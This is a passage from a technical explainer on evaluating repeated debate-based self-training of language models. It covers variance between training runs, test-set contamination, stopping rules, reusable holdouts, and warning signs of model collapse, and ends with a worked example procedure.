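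All these calculations treat the trained model as fixed, so they can show whether this particular model got worse, but not whether a second round *usually* makes models worse. Training also involves chance, and another run with the same settings would produce different debates, different practice solutions and a different model.

Results can vary widely between training runs. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo-2, an openly available model, on recorded solutions to maths problems with rewards assigned at random. Over 16 runs from the same starting point, accuracy rose by 4.5 points on average, but in the best run it rose from 13.5% to 80%. Anyone who saw only that run would have misjudged the method. Consensus labels contain more information than random rewards, so debate training probably varies less, but nobody has measured by how much.

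Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, the number that sets the random choices. On one test, more pairs differed significantly than chance variation in the questions would explain, but on another, fewer pairs did. A developer therefore can't assume that the variation between runs is either large or negligible.

Suppose the change in accuracy from a second round varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the limited number of questions adds a standard error of 0.8 points. With one run, the total uncertainty is √(2² + 0.8²), or 2.2 points. With unlimited questions, it would still be 2.0 points. Averaging five runs on the original questions would reduce it to 1.2 points. Srivastava and colleagues report one score for each setting, so their results can't separate the typical effect of a second round from random variation between runs.

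### Questions the model has already seen

A task is no longer held out if its questions, or close variants of them, are in the training data. GSM-Plus rewrites GSM8K's test problems, so the GSM8K test set is not an independent test for a model trained on GSM-Plus. Some of the rewritten questions, such as those that change only the wording, keep the original answer. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) uses reworded GSM8K questions to simulate a form of leakage that is harder to detect, because the model never sees the exact test text.

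If GSM-Plus is split into training and test questions, all eight variations of a problem have to go to the same side. A random split would put variations of nearly every test question in the training data. The 2,400-question version keeps the variations together, so Srivastava and colleagues could have trained on the other 8,152 questions and used the 2,400 as a clean test.

Leakage can also happen before debate training begins, because the web pages in a model's original training data may include test questions with their solutions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for this by giving models the first 60% of each question. This is how often, in percent, the models completed the rest word for word:

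| Model | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 42.2 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 33.7 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Qwen models could complete many older questions but none from the two newest sets, which is strong evidence that their training data included the older ones. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen3-8B, but no memorisation in a Llama model or an OLMo model.

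The evidence on GSM8K is less direct. *DCR* (2025) estimated contamination of 36.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applied a different probe to four small models, including Qwen3-4B, and flagged between 21% and 78% of the questions. The probe flagged none after the researchers changed the meaning of the arithmetic operators to produce texts that couldn't have been in the training data. The two probes give different kinds of estimate, and neither measures how much leakage raises a model's score.

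More recent models can have the problem in an extreme form. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four models continue writing after they had answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K's test problems with their answers, while the other three reproduced between 0.8% and 5.1%. Counting the reproduced problems as wrong cut ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. This measure is deliberately harsh, since the model might have solved some of those problems without having seen them.

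Leakage from the original training data affects every round's model, so part of it cancels out when a developer compares rounds. But training can change how readily a model recalls what it memorised. Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards for matching *wrong* majority answers, and its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose. The same training didn't help a Llama model. When they trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems instead, it improved steadily only if the rewards were correct. They conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from recall. A rise on MATH in a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that it learned anything from its consensus labels, and a fall could mean that it recalls fewer answers but reasons as well as before.

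Mao and colleagues argue that contamination isn't the whole explanation, because their random rewards sometimes produced large gains on synthetic problems that no model could have memorised. They suggest that training can bring out abilities a model already has but doesn't use reliably. Either way, a gain doesn't prove that the labels were good.

Fresh questions avoid the problem of memorised tests. Wu, Zhang and colleagues generate arithmetic problems of 1 to 20 steps. This is easy to automate but tests a narrow skill. *GSM-SEM* rewrites GSM8K or GSM-Plus questions in new ways each time while keeping the answers the same, so nobody has to work out new ones. However, a model that recognises the original problem could still recall its answer. Changing the numbers as well would prevent this.

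### Format, ceilings and floors

A fall in accuracy can come from the form of the answers, as may have happened in the first-round runs that collapsed. A developer can check by splitting the score:

accuracy = share of answers the grader can read × accuracy among those answers.

If the share of answers that the grader can read falls from 98% to 87%, while accuracy on those answers goes from 74.5% to 74.7%, the model's overall accuracy falls from 73% to 65%. The unreadable answers may come from harder questions, so the developer should also regrade a sample by hand.

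Gains need the same check. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen models without instruction training did much worse on MATH-500 when the question came in the official chat format. Much of the apparent gain from training was adaptation to that format. Training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score only to about what the untrained model scored without the format. Test conditions may also explain why *DCR* reports 59.5% for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K and Srivastava and colleagues report 90.7%, although they may have used different versions of the model. To compare rounds fairly, a developer has to keep the prompt, the answer limit, the grader and the test version the same. Test versions can differ because questions get corrected, as Li and colleagues did with some GSM-Plus questions in July 2024.

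A model's starting score limits what a test can detect. After training on maths, Qwen-14B got 98% of ARC-Easy right, so it could gain at most 2 more points. An easy test like this can detect a loss of basic skills quite precisely, but a model could become much worse at hard science questions without any change in its score. Qwen-1.5B scored about 20% on GPQA before and after its first round, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that does no better than guessing can hardly score lower, so a steady score is weak evidence that it has forgotten nothing.

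## Rules for deciding when to stop

A developer needs a rule for deciding from held-out scores whether to run another training round, and should write it down before seeing any scores. Otherwise it is easy to justify one more round, or keeping whichever model happened to score best.

### The parts of a rule

A stopping rule has five parts: the score to watch, the smallest gain that counts as an improvement, the number of poor rounds to tolerate (often called the *patience*), the maximum number of rounds, and the choice of which model to keep. Here are invented validation scores for five rounds, in percent:

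| Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70.0 | 74.0 | 74.4 | 76.0 | 75.5 | 75.2 |

With a minimum gain of 1 point and a patience of one round, training ends after round 2, which gained only 0.4 points. With a patience of two, training continues past round 2, accuracy rises again in round 3, and training ends after round 5. The developer can then keep the last model, at 75.2%, or go back to the best one, at 76.0%. Going back requires only the disk space for the saved weights.

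The stopping point also depends on which earlier score each new one has to beat. If each score is compared with the previous round's and scores alternate between 73% and 75%, every second round counts as an improvement, so a rule with a patience of two never stops training. Comparing each score with the best so far avoids this.

The minimum gain has to be chosen with the noise in test scores in mind. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of roughly 1.2 points. A model that has stopped improving has about a 20% chance of appearing to gain at least 1 point. A model that really gained 2 points has the same chance of appearing to gain less than 1, and if that happens with a patience of one, training ends too early. More patience makes an early stop less likely but requires extra rounds.

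The untrained model should be among the candidates. Qwen-7B got worse at GSM8K in its first round and didn't recover in the second, so the untrained model was the best choice for that task.

### The rule in Debate, Train, Evolve

Srivastava and colleagues give two versions of their rule. In the main text, training ends when the average validation reward has stagnated for two rounds, or after five rounds. In the published algorithm, it ends the first time the validation reward improves by less than 1% over the previous round.

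The two versions can stop training at quite different points. If the reward starts at 2.00 and then goes 2.10, 2.11, 2.17, 2.17, 2.16 over five rounds, the algorithm stops after round 2, where the gain is 0.5%, while the main text's version would continue to round 5. The algorithm also returns the latest model, which has just failed to improve. If the algorithm had used GSM8K accuracy as its score, it would have stopped training Qwen-7B after round 1 and returned a model that scored 88.3%, below the untrained model's 90.7%.

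The bigger problem is that the validation reward probably measures agreement with the consensus instead of accuracy. In the earlier example of three copies voting on hard yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 40% to 20% over three rounds. The reward rose by more than 1% in each round, so the algorithm would not have stopped training.

Using true answers in place of the consensus would not fully fix this, because the reward also favours brevity. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, all are in the right format, and they average 240 tokens. The reward is about 1.60 + 0.50 + 0.07 = 2.17. After another round, only 76% are right but they average 120 tokens, and the reward is 1.52 + 0.50 + 0.18 = 2.20. That is an improvement of more than 1%, so training would go on after a 4-point loss of accuracy. (The appendix lists an "answer correctness reward" and no brevity term, so the code may behave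 differently.)

It is also unclear which questions the check uses. The paper's table of data sets lists no validation questions for GSM8K. It lists 10,552 for GSM-Plus, but the training debates were drawn from those questions. The experiments also do not show the rule in use, since Qwen-7B received a second round of training on GSM8K after losing accuracy in the first.

### Choosing the best of six on the test set

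Choosing training settings poses the same problem as choosing a round. Most of Srivastava and colleagues' first-round scores (15 of the 18 for GSM8K, GSM-Plus and ARC-Challenge) are the best of six test results, so they are probably too high.

We can estimate by how much. If six runs are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will exceed the true accuracy by an average of 1.27 standard errors. With a standard error of 1.2 points, as for a model at about 73% on GSM8K, this is 1.5 points. But all six runs answered the same questions, so they share some of their luck. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the inflation is

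1.27 × 1.2 × √(1 − 0.5) = 1.1 points.

It is smaller still when one setting really is better than the others, because that setting then wins on merit.

The six runs of Qwen-3B on GSM8K score between 84.0% and 86.1%, about as much variation as chance would produce if all six were equally accurate. The main table shows a gain of 2.0 points, but the average gain across the six runs is 1.0, so half of the reported improvement may be luck.

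Luck can't explain the large gains on GSM-Plus. The six models in the main table gain 8.9 points on average, compared with 4.9 across all 36 runs. Most of that gap probably comes from real differences between settings, since longer training usually helped, and a proper validation set would have picked many of the same settings.

But the validation questions would have to come from the task itself. In the GSM8K runs that use each model's best GSM-Plus setting, four of the six models end below their untrained GSM8K scores. Llama-3B's best GSM-Plus setting is one of those that collapsed on GSM8K, where accuracy fell to 3.3%.

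### When tasks disagree

After one round, Qwen-7B's accuracy fell by 2.35 points on GSM8K but rose by 6.09 on GSM-Plus and 3.67 on ARC-Challenge. These figures come from three separately trained copies, but suppose they described a single model and a developer had to decide whether to keep it.

- A rule based on the average accepts the model, because the average change is a gain of 2.5 points.
- A rule that allows no task to lose more than 1 point rejects it because of GSM8K.
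- A weighted average can go either way. If the other two tasks have equal weights, the result turns negative once GSM8K has more than about 68% of the total.

A homework helper for young children might get 80% of its questions at the level of GSM8K, with the rest split equally between the other two kinds. The weighted change would then be a loss of 0.9 points. An even mix of all three kinds would give a gain.

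Deciding how many extra correct answers in science make up for one lost answer in simple arithmetic is a value judgement that depends on who will use the model and how much harm a mistake could do them. More data would make the estimates of the three changes more precise, but it wouldn't settle that judgement. The written rule should therefore state the weights or limits, so that other people can see them and disagree.

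A limit on losses also has to specify whether the developer must prove that the loss is below the limit or someone else must prove that it is above. With a standard error of 1.2 points, the 95% interval for Qwen-7B's loss on GSM8K runs from about 0 to 4.7 points, so the result doesn't prove that the loss exceeds 1 point. But if the developer had to prove that the loss was below 1 point, even a measured change of zero would fail, because its interval would include a loss of 2.4 points. A 1-point limit is therefore too strict for a test of this size.

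Choosing another model sometimes avoids the conflict. The copy of Qwen-7B that Srivastava and colleagues trained on GSM-Plus improved on all five tasks they tested, including GSM8K, so it would pass under any of the three rules. Its maths gains are less certain, though, because its training problems probably overlap with the test problems.

### How much accuracy early stopping saves

Shafayat and colleagues tested early stopping on the run that ended with a model answering 1 to every problem. They held out 1% of the DAPO training set, about 174 problems with known answers, and stopped where accuracy on these was highest. Accuracy on the other held-out sets peaked at nearly the same step, and they describe the accuracy on those sets at the stopping point as "close to optimal", without giving a figure. The 174 or so problems were enough to detect a collapse, but too few to detect a loss of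 1 or 2 points. The other sets also consisted of competition maths, so the result doesn't show that accuracy on everyday knowledge or programming would have peaked at the same time.

Wang and colleagues give numbers for a wider range of methods. They trained Qwen3-4B for 15 rounds with each of six self-training methods, none of which uses debates, and compared four ways of choosing which round's model to keep. The table shows average accuracy on MATH:

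| Model kept | Accuracy | Average round kept |
|---|---|---|
| Last round | 39.0% | 15.0 |
| Best on validation questions, with a patience of two rounds | 47.0% | 7.7 |
| Chosen by a signal that needs no answers | 46.3% | 6.3 |
| Best on the test questions | 47.2% | 7.7 |

The last row is only a benchmark, since developers could not honestly use it to decide when to stop. Relative to that benchmark, validation stopping avoided 98% of the accuracy loss from running to the end. It saved 14 points for the method that declined most and 4 for the one that declined least. The selected rounds ranged from the 4th to the 10th, so no fixed number of rounds would have suited every method.

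Wang and colleagues first describe the 15-round run that peaked at round 4 as R-Zero, which trains on majority answers. But their comparison lists that run as a simpler loop called Vanilla, and lists R-Zero separately with a peak at round 9. According to the appendix, Vanilla grades answers against the true ones. If that is right, wrong labels can't explain its decline.

Accuracy does not fall in every run. In *RemoteZero*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to locate places in aerial photographs that meet a need, such as an emergency landing area. After an initial stage with an outside checker, the previous round's model judged each new answer. Over six rounds, validation accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.0% and test accuracy from 63.2% to 71.3%, and neither fell in any round. The last round added only 0.2 points in validation and 0.5 in testing. A rule requiring a gain of at least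 1 point would have ended training there to save money, since accuracy had not fallen. When Yao and colleagues kept doubling the number of training questions, accuracy continued to rise substantially, so a plateau may only mean that the model has run out of new material.

Different tasks can level off at different times. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Sanders, Henter and colleagues (2026) trained speech models on their own labels for the emotion in a recording or the emphasised words in a sentence. The emotion labels improved mostly in the first round, while the emphasis labels took longer. These were separate models, but if a single model were trained on both kinds of label, a stopping rule based only on emotion could end training before the model had learned much about emphasis.

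Sanders and colleagues also have a different way to choose which model to keep. They find the round whose labels are most accurate on held-out recordings, then train a new model from scratch on that round's data. A debate-training version would train the original model on the consensus labels from the best round, which would remove the drift accumulated over earlier rounds. The new model would need its own validation test, since the scores used to choose the round belong to a different model.

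### Stopping within a round

Testing only between rounds can miss a collapse within a round. In Srivastava and colleagues' first round, one Llama-8B run collapsed on GSM8K between 5,000 and 10,000 steps. A developer who had saved and tested the model halfway through could have kept that version and lost only computing time.

Lin stops training within each stage. In the coding experiments, each short run starts from the best version in the previous run and lasts three steps longer than that run took to reach it. If a run peaks at step 8, the next lasts 11 steps. The limit can therefore grow by at most three steps at a time, and a lucky early score could cut the next run short.

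The stopping rule helped REINFORCE, but GRPO nearly matched the result without one. Here, the training method mattered about as much as the stopping point. Lin also reports a single trial in which another model, Gemma-3-4B, peaked at 32.8% and ended at 0%, so Qwen models are not the only ones that need such a rule.

The length of each round can determine whether self-training works. Sanders and colleagues compared 3, 10 and 50 passes through the data between relabellings. Labels for both emotion and emphasis deteriorated with 50 passes, while training was much more stable with 3 or 10.

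### How repeated use wears out a validation set

A developer who checks five rounds of training under each of six settings has 30 scores to choose from. If all the models were equally good and the errors in their scores were independent, with a standard error of 1.2 points, the highest of the 30 scores would overstate accuracy by about 2.4 points. The highest of 100 would overstate it by about 3 points.

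The damage can be worse when each score influences what the developer tries next. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the best of 100 lists of random answers will get about 54% right by luck. If only the lists that scored above 50%, roughly half of them, vote on each question, the vote gets about 57%, although on new questions it would still get 50%. Each score contains a little information about the correct answers, and the vote combines it. Blum and Hardt used this trick in *The Ladder* (2015) to show how competitors can climb a public leaderboard without learning anything.

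Their remedy is for the leaderboard to reveal less. It shows a new score, rounded, only if that score beats the previous best by a certain step, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a step of 1 point, validation scores of 73.1, 73.6, 75.4 and 74.9 would appear as 73, 73, 75 and 75. Another version sets the step automatically from the standard error of the paired difference between the new entry and the best one so far.

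This suits a developer who is looking for the best round, but it hides losses. A model that had fallen to 3% would appear as 75, the same as one that had only levelled off. For tasks meant to detect forgetting, the program would also have to report any loss beyond the limit.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a more general method in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015). It uses two sets of questions with known answers. The developer can consult the working set freely, but only a program can read the holdout. When the developer asks for a score, the program compares the scores on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the working-set score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. The holdout becomes less reliable mainly through requests where the two scores disagree.

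In one simulation, the labels were random, so no classifier could really do better than 50%. Using an ordinary holdout to choose which inputs to include produced a classifier that looked more than 60% accurate on that holdout. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed near 50%.

Choosing among five rounds with one setting will cause little overfitting to a validation set of 1,000 questions, so neither method is worth the trouble. The methods become more useful when a team tests hundreds of models on the same questions, but even then the final score should come from a test set that nobody has used.

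### Warning signs that need no answers

Debate training is most attractive where correct answers are scarce, so a warning sign that doesn't require them would be valuable. Wu, Yang and Sun's method for finding the best round without fresh correct answers works only for linear regression. For language models, researchers have tried using the model's agreement with itself, its uncertainty, and how much it changes on a fixed set of inputs as warning signs.

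Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, makes the strongest case for such signs. A small language model learned from simple children's stories, and each later generation trained increasingly on stories that the previous one had written. Zhang gave every generation the same 2,000 prompts and measured its *entropy*, or uncertainty about the next token:

entropy = −Σ *p* × ln *p*,

where the sum covers every possible token. With two equally likely tokens the entropy is 0.69, and with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.33. Zhang also measured how far the model's internal response to the prompts moved from one generation to the next. A shrinking entropy or movement counted as a warning.

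The warning came before visible collapse in all five runs, by a median of two generations. But Zhang counted a warning once entropy had halved, and counted collapse only when *perplexity*, a measure of how badly the model predicts real text, reached five times its best value and never recovered. A developer watching perplexity would have noticed a problem well before then.

Zhang's second experiment shows how much the thresholds matter. It used GPT-2, an older model with 124 million weights, and compared training entirely on the model's own text with a mixture that included 10% real text:

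| Generation | Own text: entropy | Own text: perplexity | 10% real text: entropy | 10% real text: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

The entropy warning is triggered when entropy falls below 1.74, half its starting value. When the model trained only on its own text, the warning came in generation 4, after perplexity had begun to rise in generation 3. An ordinary validation test with a patience of one would have stopped training earlier. When the model trained on a mixture that included real text, the warning came in generation 2, but it was false, because the model never collapsed and ended with a lower perplexity than it started with.

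Some evidence suggests that stopping sooner makes a model easier to repair. In one run, Zhang tried to restore models from four generations by training them briefly on data that included 0.5% real text. Perplexity fell to 64 for generation 2 and 57 for generation 4, but only to 124 for generation 8. With longer training and 10% real text, all four models ended with perplexities between 37 and 41.

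In other experiments, entropy did not move in a consistent direction. Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model wrote nearly random text before its fixed answer of 1, so its entropy was very high, and a rule to stop when entropy falls would have missed the collapse. In Wang and colleagues' Vanilla run, entropy and the spread of rewards fluctuated without giving any warning. Entropy can also fall when a model is improving, because it becomes more certain of the answer as it learns to solve a problem.

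Agreement is just as ambiguous. In the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues studied, agreement and the KL divergence jumped only as accuracy fell, so monitoring them would have confirmed the damage but given little warning of it.

Wang and colleagues' measure of how much new information each round's data contains is the most successful answer-free signal so far. In their comparison, stopping by this measure ended 0.8 points below the best possible choice on average. After each round, a small language model is trained to predict that round's questions and answers, then tested on the next round's. The main model's training stops when, for two rounds in a row, the new text is harder to predict than the old by less than a tenth of the first round's increase.

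For all six methods, the signal first fell below this threshold between one and four rounds before accuracy peaked. The stopping round stayed the same in 96% of trials when the researchers matched the lengths of the texts, and in 78% when they used only a quarter of the data. The signal failed when they switched from maths to programming partway through. The small model had been trained only on maths, so the programming text looked new for too long, and the signal crossed the threshold two rounds after the peak. Retraining the small model on the first programming round fixed this.

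In debate training, developers usually choose the questions and the model writes only the solutions. A fresh batch of unusual questions could make the data look new even if the solutions had become repetitive, and nobody has tested the signal in that setting. For now, it makes more sense to treat a change in any of these signs as a reason to test the model against true answers than as a substitute for that test.

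### A worked procedure

Suppose a developer wants to improve a 7-billion-weight model at school maths without harming its knowledge of science and everyday life.

*Data splits.* The model debates GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. The developer divides GSM8K's 1,319 test problems in two and keeps each problem's GSM-Plus variations with it. The validation set has 659 original problems and their 5,272 variations, and the sealed test set has the other 660 and their 5,280 variations. The developer won't train on science, so all 1,418 of ARC-Challenge's training and validation questions can be used for validation. CommonsenseQA's 1,221 validation questions can be used too. The test questions of both collections stay sealed.

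The developer tracks validation accuracy on GSM-Plus. A round counts as an improvement if it scores at least 1 point higher than the last improvement. Training stops after two rounds in a row without an improvement, or after five rounds in total. A round is not eligible to be kept if the model has lost more than 3 points on either ARC-Challenge or CommonsenseQA compared with the untrained model. The developer will keep the model from the latest eligible round that counted as an improvement, or the untrained model if there isn't one.

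During each round, a program saves the model every 500 steps, has it answer 100 validation questions, and records its accuracy, the share of answers that the grader can read, the average answer length and the most common final answer. If a quarter of the answers are "1", something has gone wrong, and the developer goes back to an earlier saved version.

*Test after each round.* The prompt, the grader and the answer limit stay the same throughout. These are invented results, in percent:

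| Round | GSM-Plus | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.0 | 87.0 | 79.5 |
| 1 | 72.4 | 89.1 | 82.0 |
| 2 | 73.9 | 88.5 | 81.1 |
| 3 | 74.3 | 86.2 | 78.0 |
| 4 | 73.6 | 83.1 | 75.2 |

Rounds 1 and 2 count as improvements. Round 3 beats round 2 by only 0.4 points, and round 4 is worse than round 2, so training stops after round 4. Round 4 has also lost 3.9 points in science and 4.3 in everyday knowledge, which would have made it ineligible. Round 3 has the highest maths score, but the developer keeps round 2 because round 3's lead is smaller than the noise and its scores on the other two tasks had already begun to fall.

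*The developer repeats the run if there is money for it.* This means training two more models for two rounds each, with different random seeds, and scoring them on the validation questions. If either model collapses, the recipe is unreliable, even if the first model is good.

The developer opens the sealed test only once, to compare the round-2 model with the untrained one on the same questions, treating each GSM-Plus problem and its variations as a group. The gain on GSM-Plus might be 4.8 points instead of the 5.9 in validation, partly because the developer used the validation scores to help choose the round. The developer should report the 4.8. If the test instead shows a loss of 5 points in science, the developer rejects the model. A second attempt, even with the round-1 model, needs new test questions.
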